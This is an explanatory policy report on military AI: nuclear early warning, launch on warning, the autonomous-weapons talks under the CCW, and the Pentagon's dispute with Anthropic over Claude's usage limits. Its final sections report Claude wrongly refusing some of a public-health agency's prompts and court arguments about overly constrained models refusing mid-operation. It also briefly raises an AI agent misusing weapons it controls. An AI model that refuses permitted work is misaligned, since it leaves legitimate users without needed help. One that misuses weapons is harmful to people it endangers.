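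Since existing systems are partly automatic, legislators would first have to decide which software counts as AI. A broad definition might force a state to remove programs that have worked for years, while a narrow one could let suppliers bring in new models under another name. Gillibrand's bill doesn't ban AI in early warning. Its definition of high-consequence applications mentions nuclear command and control, but the only uses the Pentagon must put in that category are target selection and launch.

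The main argument against keeping AI out of launch decisions is that it could catch false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, apparently because sunlight reflected from clouds resembled the light of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false. A program trained on thousands of such reflections might have identified the error sooner, and the next officer might be less sceptical than Petrov.

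The argument is good, but a very accurate program can still mislead a president, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a warning system raises 10,000 alarms, only one of which is real, and an AI program judges 99% of alarms correctly. It would dismiss about 9,900 false alarms, which is a large benefit. But it would wrongly confirm about 100, so an alarm it confirmed would still have about a 99% chance of being false. A president who heard that a 99% accurate program had confirmed an attack might easily think there was a 99% chance the attack was real.

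These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody knows the real accuracy, because there has never been a large missile attack to train or test the software on. Developers would have to use simulations and recordings of test launches. An enemy could also feed the system misleading data, a danger Garcia describes in *AI in military decision-making*.

AI could also weaken the best existing protection against false alarms, which is to compare different sensors. Gates describes a night in 1979 when a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with a report of a Soviet attack. A second call raised the number of missiles to 2,200. About a minute before Brzezinski meant to phone Carter, the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launch. Someone had loaded an exercise tape into a computer. If a single AI program had combined all the sensor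 data before anyone saw it, a fault in that program might have hidden the disagreement between the warning systems.

A narrower rule could keep most of the benefit. Officers could use AI to find reasons to doubt an alarm, but not as evidence that an attack was real, and they would still see each sensor's data separately. An enemy might still cause the AI to classify a real attack as a false alarm, which would be a serious problem for a state that depends on launching before impact but much less so for one that can absorb the attack and respond later.

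Some organisations favour reviews over bans. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), wants every nuclear-armed state to re-examine its systems for dangers that AI could introduce. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Converging Risks* (2026), recommends independent review, records of what the software did and tests of how people use it. A state can take these steps alone and with little sacrifice. Their value depends on whether reviewers can stop a system from going into service.

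No state could confirm that a rival had obeyed any of these software rules. A state will not show foreign inspectors the code that controls its nuclear forces, since they might find a way to disable it. Even if it did, it could install different code after they left. A state should therefore adopt limits on warning software only if they make its own decisions safer regardless of what its rival does.

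### Ending launch on warning

A president could end launch on warning by removing it from the war plans and telling commanders not to expect such an order. The missiles could stay in their silos, ready to fire. The change would prevent a launch on a false alarm, whether the alarm came from AI, an older program, a hacker or a tired officer.

Critics of giving up launch on warning argue that it would make US missile silos easy targets. Russia knows where the silos are, and if the United States will not fire before impact, Russia can expect to destroy most of the missiles on the ground. Launch on warning forces Russia to consider that its warheads may hit empty silos. Giving up that threat could weaken deterrence, especially in a crisis when Russian leaders already expect war.

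The danger of ending launch on warning depends on how many submarines would survive a first strike. Hans Kristensen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 400 warheads on silo-based missiles and 970 on submarine missiles. If Russia destroyed every silo and half of the submarine warheads, about 485 submarine warheads would remain. It is hard to see what a Russian leader could hope to gain from an attack if the United States could retaliate with that many. But if better sensors and AI made submarines easy to find, ending launch on warning would become much more dangerous.

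The people who give the orders must survive as well. An attack on Washington could kill the president and cut communications before anyone decides how to respond. A state that ends launch on warning therefore has to spend money on protected command posts and several ways of reaching its submarines. If it neglects them, it will face pressure to delegate launch authority in advance or give it to a machine.

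Russia and China seem unlikely to follow. Russia's nuclear doctrine, which Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, lists reliable information about a missile launch against Russia among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's reports on the Chinese armed forces describe preparations for what Chinese writers call an "early warning counterstrike". Both countries are less confident than the United States that their submarines would survive, so they have a stronger reason to fire early. An American decision would not remove that reason, but it would make an American launch by mistake less likely, which would also benefit Russia and China.

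### Taking missiles off alert

A president who has promised not to launch on warning can still break that promise under pressure. Taking missiles off alert adds a physical delay. Technicians can lock open a switch in the launch circuit, or remove the warheads and store them elsewhere. Making the missile ready to launch again would take hours, days or weeks, depending on the method. The delay would guard against false alarms, unauthorised launches and a leader's panic.

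In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush set a precedent by taking US bombers and 450 older Minuteman II missiles off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev soon responded with reductions of his own. But the Minuteman IIs were due for retirement anyway, and the United States kept hundreds of newer missiles on alert.

Opponents fear that a crisis could start a race to put missiles back on alert. One government might start to put its warheads back as a precaution, and the other might see this as preparation for an attack. If the first needed one day and the second needed three, the first might be tempted to strike during the two days when only its missiles were ready. Missiles on constant alert don't create this temptation, because neither side can get ready before the other.

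The danger is smaller if each side keeps some submarines at sea, ready to retaliate. The side that restored its silo-based missiles first would then gain little, because it still could not disarm the other. This works well for the United States but less well for Russia and China. They would probably insist on keeping some mobile missiles ready, which would make the agreement less effective.

Inspectors can check whether warheads have been removed, unlike a promise about software, but they would need access to missile bases. On-site inspections under New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Wider disarmament diplomacy is also doing badly. A conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus in May 2026. In October, China and Russia voted against a Japanese resolution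 on nuclear abolition, and the United States abstained (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026).

### Retiring silo-based missiles

The most drastic of these measures would remove the missiles and destroy their silos. The main reason for launching on warning is to save missiles that cannot move or hide, so without them the United States would have far less reason to launch quickly. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, argued in 2016 that submarines and bombers were enough to deter an attack, and that silo-based missiles could start an accidental war because a president cannot recall them after launch.

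Supporters of the silos reply that an attacker trying to disarm the United States would have to fire at least 400 warheads, probably about 800, deep into American territory, which no leader could mistake for a limited war. Without the silos, an attacker could aim at a few submarine and bomber bases and some command centres, and might persuade itself that the United States would not retaliate with full force. They also see the silos as a backup in case someone learns to track submarines. Whether their argument is stronger than Perry's depends on whether a deliberate attack is a greater danger than an accident.

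Retiring the silo-based missiles would also be hard to reverse. The United States could restore launch on warning in a day, but rebuilding a silo force would take many years. As long as the future of submarine detection is uncertain, this is a good reason to end launch on warning before deciding whether to scrap the missiles.

Retiring the missiles faces the most political opposition. The Air Force would lose one of its main missions, and senators from Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming would see their states lose bases and jobs. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that Sentinel, the replacement for the present missiles, would cost about $141 billion. In November 2026 the Air Force's chief of staff listed the start of construction on Sentinel's infrastructure among the service's achievements. The *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* includes modernising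 strategic forces among Senate appropriators' priorities for extra money. Each new contract gives more companies and towns a reason to defend the programme and reduces the savings from cancelling it.

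## Restricting autonomous weapons by treaty

Unlike giving leaders more time before a nuclear launch, giving up autonomous weapons could leave a state exposed if its enemy kept them, so most proposals to restrict these weapons are for a treaty. The main forum so far has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose 128 parties decide by consensus. It has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and campaigners want to add one on autonomous weapons.

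### What the treaty would ban and what it would regulate

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, support a treaty in two parts. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot predict and limit, and any that target people. The second would allow the rest, but would limit their targets, limit where and for how long they operate, and require human supervision.

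The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) has draft wording for the ban on targeting people. States could not develop or use an autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase that closely follows the 1997 landmine treaty. They also could not use a target profile that represents people. A target profile is the pattern of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a target, such as the shape and heat of a tank. A weapon that targets tanks would stay legal even though tanks have crews, because its profile describes a vehicle.

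The ICRC doubts that armed forces could use autonomous weapons against people without a serious risk of attacking civilians, wounded soldiers or soldiers who are surrendering. It also warns that the weapons could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

The limit on targets would allow the remaining weapons to strike only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. A bus that carries soldiers for one trip is a lawful target during that trip, but it may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. Limits on area and duration address a similar problem. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) points out that users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what their weapon will hit, or when and where. A weapon that searches a stretch of sea for ten minutes will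 probably find what its crew expected, but the crew has much less idea what a weapon will meet if it roams over a province for two days.

Three cases show how much the proposal would change. A ship's missile defence would stay almost the same, because an incoming missile is military by nature, the guns cover a small area for a short time, and the crew can stop them firing. If the guns could also fire at aircraft, the navy would have to exclude airliners from the target profile or have a person approve shots at aircraft.

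The second case is a drone that finishes its attack after jamming cuts its radio link. Here it matters whether a person had already chosen the target. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the CCW's expert group, explained the group's working definition on 4 September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. Attackers who pick out a particular formation have determined the targets themselves, but a weapon that is given a category and selects which objects in it to attack is autonomous.

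On this reading, a drone that keeps following the tank its pilot marked seems to fall outside the definition, but it is covered if its software can switch to another tank when the first one disappears. The treaty could still allow it, within limits on area and time, because a tank is military by nature. A drone that loses its link and goes looking for soldiers would be illegal. The hardest case is a drone that keeps following one soldier whom the pilot chose. A human made the decision to attack, but the soldier may surrender in the last few seconds, when no human is watching.

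Both organisations want to ban the third case, a swarm that hunts people down. However, the experts' draft of July 2026 did not ban targeting people, and the ICRC was still asking for such a ban in late November.

### Which routes to catastrophe the treaty would block

The ICRC's main aim is to protect civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight, so its proposal only partly addresses the dangers of escalation and seizure of power. The limit on targets does nothing to prevent escalation, because an enemy warship is clearly a military target and sinking one could start a great-power war. The limits on area, duration and supervision are more useful. An uncrewed boat that may fire only within five miles of its convoy, and only while someone is watching it, is much less likely to attack a foreign patrol that nobody meant to fight.

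The ban on targeting people could make it harder to seize power with autonomous weapons, since a government would have no stock of them to use against a crowd. To have this effect, the ban must cover development, because CCW rules apply to armed conflict and a protocol that restricted only use might not cover soldiers who shoot demonstrators in peacetime. The ICRC's draft covers development "in all circumstances". A ruler planning a coup would be unlikely to obey the treaty, but it might have stopped earlier governments from buying the weapons.

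### What armed forces would lose

Ukraine offers the best evidence of what armies would lose under such a treaty, because both sides there depend on small drones and constantly jam each other's. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated the same year that autonomous guidance raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need about 1.3 drones for each hit instead of about seven. These are wartime estimates, and drones with and without the software probably didn't fly in the same conditions, but even a much smaller gain would matter to an army short of drones and pilots.

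The proposal would preserve much of this gain, because it comes from software that follows a vehicle the pilot has already chosen. Since 2024 both armies have also flown drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, although the cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag. The treaty would most limit drones that lose contact before the pilot finds a target or that fly too far for a reliable link, which could still look for tanks but not for infantry.

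The ban on targeting people would be a serious handicap in Ukraine, where the target is often one or two soldiers on foot. An outnumbered army would not be allowed to hold a strip of ground with machines that attack anyone who crosses it, and would have to defend it with soldiers, mines or drones under human control.

Defence against swarms needs fast decisions. Suppose a base's radar detects 20 drones three kilometres away, approaching at 50 metres per second, which gives the defenders 60 seconds. If an officer needs five seconds to approve each shot, they can approve only 12, and eight drones get through even if every shot hits. If the officer can approve the whole engagement at once and watch for mistakes, the guns may have time to fire at all 20. The supervision rule would therefore weaken the defence only slightly if it let a person oversee a group of shots, but it could be fatal if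 it required approval for each one.

Restrictions would also expose more people to attack. Drone pilots usually work within range of enemy weapons, and Russian units hunt Ukrainian pilots. One person supervising ten autonomous drones can do the work of ten pilots, so a treaty that kept one pilot per drone would put nine more people in danger.

Reports differ on how many weapons in Ukraine already attack without a human decision. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that armies now deploy autonomous weapons there. NPR reported in November that humans still remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a digest of press coverage. Part of the disagreement may be about whether a drone that guides itself for the last few hundred metres counts as autonomous.

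### The case against a ban

Opponents of a ban point out that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. According to Banner and Backbone, citing a *Newsweek* report, the United States argued in a working paper of 4 November 2026 that autonomous functions could help armed forces obey this law and reduce the risk to civilians. It also argued that states can update non-binding rules faster as the technology changes. A treaty would create different rules for countries that ratified it and those that didn't, which is awkward for allies fighting side by side.

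Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that the weapons offered large advantages, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. India warned against stigmatising the technology and noted that countries face different threats. Even the Netherlands, which led the talks and wants clearer rules, has acknowledged the "military necessity of autonomous capabilities" (Government of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80*).

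The appeal to existing law is weaker than it sounds, because a rule requiring commanders to spare civilians doesn't specify how long a drone may search a town by itself, and two honest lawyers could give very different answers. The argument about accuracy could be right, but like the wider claim that military AI saves civilians, it lacks public test results. Banner and Backbone found none in the press coverage it reviewed. Even good results would be a reason to allow only the weapons that passed, not weapons whose effects nobody can predict.

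The objection about cheating is harder to answer. A government that keeps the treaty may lose soldiers, or a war, to one that signs it and secretly leaves the autonomous mode in its drones. Russia has broken other agreements with Ukraine, and no Ukrainian government would risk its army on a promise it could not check.

### Why verification is difficult

As with the South Korean sentry gun, an inspector cannot tell from a drone's exterior whether it will wait for a human order before attacking. A drone that needs human approval may be able to attack without it hours later, after an engineer loads new software from a memory card. The camera and processor it uses to recognise landmarks for navigation may also let it recognise targets such as trucks.

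The experts' definition helps a little here, because it covers what a weapon can do as well as what it did in a particular attack. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence published an analysis of a captured Russian drone, the V2U, and reported that it could search for and choose targets with AI, running on a commercial computer module with an Nvidia processor. Under the experts' definition, such a finding could be evidence of a violation even if nobody knew how the drone had behaved in flight. But the Ukrainians had the drone only because they were at war, and an army could wipe or encrypt the software before launch.

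In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, proposed that each weapon system keep a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered. The state would give a treaty body a digital fingerprint of each record. If someone later questioned an attack, the state would produce the record, and inspectors could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. This would make it harder to invent a human decision afterwards. But it would not reveal unrecorded attacks, and a state could hide a second control system that keeps no records. Records could also lack a drone's last data, because a jammed drone cannot send them before it explodes. Armed forces would also resist handing over records that show how they find and attack targets.

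Inspectors could instead look at *doctrine and tests* by reading manuals, watching exercises and counting how many pilots a unit trains for each drone. If a unit had 1,000 attack drones and 20 pilots, inspectors might suspect that it planned to use the drones autonomously. These checks have an advantage over inspecting a single weapon because they reveal habits that an army cannot change quickly. But an army can show inspectors a different manual from the one it would use in war, or train on supervised drones while keeping autonomous software ready. Türkiye has already sought to limit what inspectors could ask for. When it joined the experts' consensus in September, it put on record that nothing in their report should require states to share source code or training data.

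States could agree to cap the number of armed drones each may have, autonomous or not, so that nobody would need to inspect the drones' software. Satellites and inspectors might be able to verify such a cap for large aircraft, ships and submarines, which need runways or docks and take years to build. Verifying it for small drones is close to hopeless, because Ukraine and Russia each make them by the million, many in small workshops and from parts that hobbyists also buy. A cap would also restrict remotely piloted drones, which the treaty was never meant to cover.

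No combination of these checks would make a state at war confident enough to give up small autonomous drones that its enemy can build. The checks might be good enough for a slower competition in large weapons, where each side has only a few, a violation takes years to matter, and the other side has time to respond.

### How the talks reached the decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. In 2023 they told their expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, told the group that its draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later over 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision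 Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It gives a working definition of autonomous weapons and confirms that the laws of war apply to them. It requires human judgement and control to ensure that people who use these weapons obey the law, and lists measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

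The negotiators reached consensus by deleting provisions. The July draft would have prohibited weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Brazil complained in September that the final text had diluted the prohibitions and lost the references to reliability, predictability and traceability. Austria blamed a few unnamed delegations for demanding fundamental changes at the last minute. The negotiators had already removed the limit to objects that are military by nature before July. In March, Belgium had warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

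A state that already claims to obey the laws of war would give up very little under the remaining text. Türkiye stated that the wording on human control sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. It also opposed using the report as a step towards a binding treaty.

In October the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. According to A News, a Turkish broadcaster, 163 states supported the call. Fewer states backed a legally binding instrument, with 98 in favor halfway through the November conference, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

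That conference, which reviews the CCW every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Human Rights Watch (2026) announced beforehand that it, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted the conference to order one year of negotiations on a binding protocol. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, proposed two years. The United States wanted five more years of expert work towards a non-binding text.

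Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia was deliberately filibustering, while the American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept, according to Banner and Backbone. Both governments, like Israel's, opposed a binding treaty, but they used different methods. Russia's delays also helped states that preferred voluntary rules but didn't want to say so publicly.

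The conference ended on Saturday 21 November. Some countries had refused the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument over the next two years. According to a later A News article, the experts are to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

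Both reactions are reasonable. The experts' new mandate to develop an instrument goes further than their old task of listing its elements. But no state has promised to accept any legal limit, and none has to change a weapons programme before 2028.

Press reports conflict on whether France and Germany support binding rules. The *Guardian* listed them, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, among the countries that resisted a binding law. NPR counted both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The conference documents suggest a position between the two. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a working paper for 44 countries, including France and Germany, repeating the call for negotiations on "an instrument". In September 2026 France told the preparatory meeting that the next mandate could be for negotiations, but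 that it would accept whatever could win consensus. Germany asked for work on a "meaningful instrument" but did not specify its legal form.

Both countries had supported negotiations, but neither document commits them to a binding result. A reporter could accurately place them in either camp, depending on whether the question was about negotiating or being bound. The documents don't show what the countries' diplomats argued for in the closed sessions in November.

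### Where supporters could go next

Supporters of a treaty could keep negotiating by consensus in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) until 2028. South Africa, South Korea and India warned in September against splitting the talks between forums. The CCW includes the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, so any limit it agrees would apply to the countries that make many of the weapons, but each of them can also block it. A treaty that needs Russia's consent will probably require little that Russia isn't already willing to do, and Russia wants states to decide for themselves how humans control their weapons.

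A majority of the parties to the CCW can get round the veto, at least at first, by calling a conference under Article 8 to negotiate a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots puts the threshold at 65, and in August it counted 66 parties among the countries that accepted the experts' text as a basis for negotiations. That margin is very thin, and a government that likes the text may still refuse to force a conference on the United States and Russia. Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so Russia might still be able to block any agreement even if it could not prevent the conference.

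The UN General Assembly can start negotiations by a vote. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at a conference. A treaty negotiated there could cover policing and internal repression as well as armed conflict, which matters for the risk that someone uses autonomous weapons to seize power. There seem to be enough votes. But Russia has called discussion outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons counterproductive, and the main military powers could vote against the treaty and ignore it.

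A group of *willing states* could also write a treaty by themselves. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an opinion article by Kyle Volpi Hiebert for a Canadian research institute, argues for a version of this, in which middle powers agree on a code of conduct now and preserve it until the great powers see its value. At the latest international summit on responsible military AI, in Spain, 35 of 85 countries signed a declaration of this kind, but the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not. The landmine treaty gives some hope, since the United States gradually reduced its stocks even though it never joined. Singapore takes the opposite view, that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that can build and operate these weapons.

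The best forum for negotiating a treaty depends on which danger it is meant to reduce. A treaty among willing states could keep machines that hunt people out of those states' armies and police forces, and might stop their companies from selling such machines to dictators. For that purpose, the General Assembly or a smaller group is more promising than two more years of talks that require consensus. A treaty from either would do little to prevent a war between the United States and China if neither country signed it.

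An agreement between the United States and China would reduce that danger more than signatures from a hundred other countries. The United States said that human control over autonomous weapons came up when Trump met Xi at the Asia-Pacific summit in November, according to the *Guardian* report that Banner and Backbone summarise. The two governments could start with a rule that keeps armed uncrewed ships and aircraft a fixed distance from the other side's crewed ones. Each side could check compliance with its own radar, without seeing the other's software.

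## Deciding whether AI suppliers may refuse military uses

An AI supplier can restrict military AI without a treaty by refusing to sell a model for certain uses, or by training and delivering it in a way that makes those uses difficult. Such restrictions are drastic for both sides because the company risks losing revenue and the armed force has to give up a capability or buy it elsewhere. The biggest dispute over such restrictions began when the Pentagon told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to drop its last limits on military use.

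### How a supplier can refuse

**Contract terms** are the simplest method. The customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes, and the supplier can sue or end the contract if the customer breaks the promise. But the supplier may never find out. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. Anthropic would probably learn of a violation only from a leak or from the Pentagon.

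**Trained refusals** don't require anyone to monitor how the model is used. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, and the model then tends to decline similar ones wherever it runs. However, a request often doesn't reveal what the answer is for. A planner can ask a model to compare two lists of vehicle positions without mentioning that a drone will attack the vehicles whose positions match. A model can also refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

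**Cloud-only delivery** means that the model runs in a data centre and the supplier never provides a copy to run inside a weapon. A drone that has lost its radio link can't use the model, so the model can't pick the drone's target in the last minute of flight. But the model can still send commands to a drone with a working link, or list targets for officers to approve.

A supplier's ability to enforce its limits also depends on who controls the data centre. Once Anthropic has given Claude to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it cannot change the model or shut it down. A supplier that kept a remote switch could enforce its limits much better, but an insider could then disable an army's software during a war. That would add to the danger of someone seizing power through secret access.

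### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which means using Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

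The ban on autonomous warfare could reduce the danger of accidental escalation, and of an AI agent misusing weapons it controls. The surveillance ban would make it harder for a government to track its opponents, so it mainly addresses the risk of a seizure of power. Neither ban covers decision-support systems, which could also contribute to escalation.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models could remove the first objection but not the second, because they would make surveillance easier.

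Defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that every Pentagon AI contract must allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers whose products could endanger its systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since they implied that Claude was both a security risk and essential to defence.

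Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to a deal.

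The Pentagon's best argument was about control during operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. No commander could accept that in the middle of an attack. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

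### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations separately. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that one of the laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets an excluded company petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the other designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans, before Lin in California.

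| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | Lin struck the designation down on 27 August | The court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September |
| Practical effect | A permanent injunction blocks this designation and the wider bans | The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic's products from its own supply chain |

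The law in Lin's case covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She read this as aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code. She concluded that openly insisting on a contract term does not make a company an adversary, even if the Pentagon no longer trusts it.

In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The statute they applied also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to Anthropic's later petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took this to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without any hostile intent. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that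 the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't let the government exclude a contractor as a supply-chain risk for being "honest and upfront" about enforcing its limits, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* appears to misstate her position, since it describes her as arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply-chain risk.

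The difference between "adversary" and "any person" explains how both rulings can stand, but the judges also interpreted the same events differently. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly, which violated the company's right to free speech. She noted that the Pentagon had written its four-page justification after Hegseth announced the result. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential.

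They also disagreed about how much Claude's refusals mattered. Lin considered the trouble at the CDC a problem with Claude's commercial version, one that Anthropic had helped resolve. The majority treated it as evidence that Claude might refuse a government user again. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin noted that the company did nothing to stop that use, and that Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection. According to Steptoe, the majority accepted that Anthropic had claimed a potential operation would break its terms.

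The majority was right that a model trained to refuse some requests can disrupt an operation even if the supplier has no access to it. This is a better argument than the Pentagon's original claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle, which the government stopped defending in Lin's court. But the two limits in dispute were contract terms, and removing them would not have changed Claude's training. Other companies also train their models to refuse some requests, so this reasoning could justify excluding almost any major supplier. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

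### What has happened since the September ruling

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its September ruling, either with the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing by the full court, calling the legal questions too narrow to deserve one (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, so anyone relying on the September ruling should check whether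 it still stands.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, but Lin's injunction stops it from punishing contractors for unrelated business with Anthropic. According to a law-firm note, Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. Other federal agencies may still use Claude. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April, during the dispute, according to news reports that Lin cites.

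### What refusal costs

**The supplier** loses business, possibly worth far more than the contract it refused. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. The company estimated that all the government's measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much as the agreement was worth in a year. This estimate assumes that the wider bans take effect. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, but Judge Lin gave this little weight because her preliminary injunction was already protecting the company.

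Even so, over 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. A partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Other suppliers can see what they might lose by refusing military uses. Trade associations told Lin that the government's actions had led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and that their members feared similar treatment. Anthropic has argued that the September ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). The effect on suppliers' safety limits is hard to measure, because a company that quietly drops a limit to avoid trouble leaves no evidence of what it would otherwise have done.

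Commanders fear that a model will stop working when they need it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 1,000 and an operation depends on 200 requests, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal is about 18%. An officer can rephrase the request or do the task by hand, but an AI agent working alone may stop.

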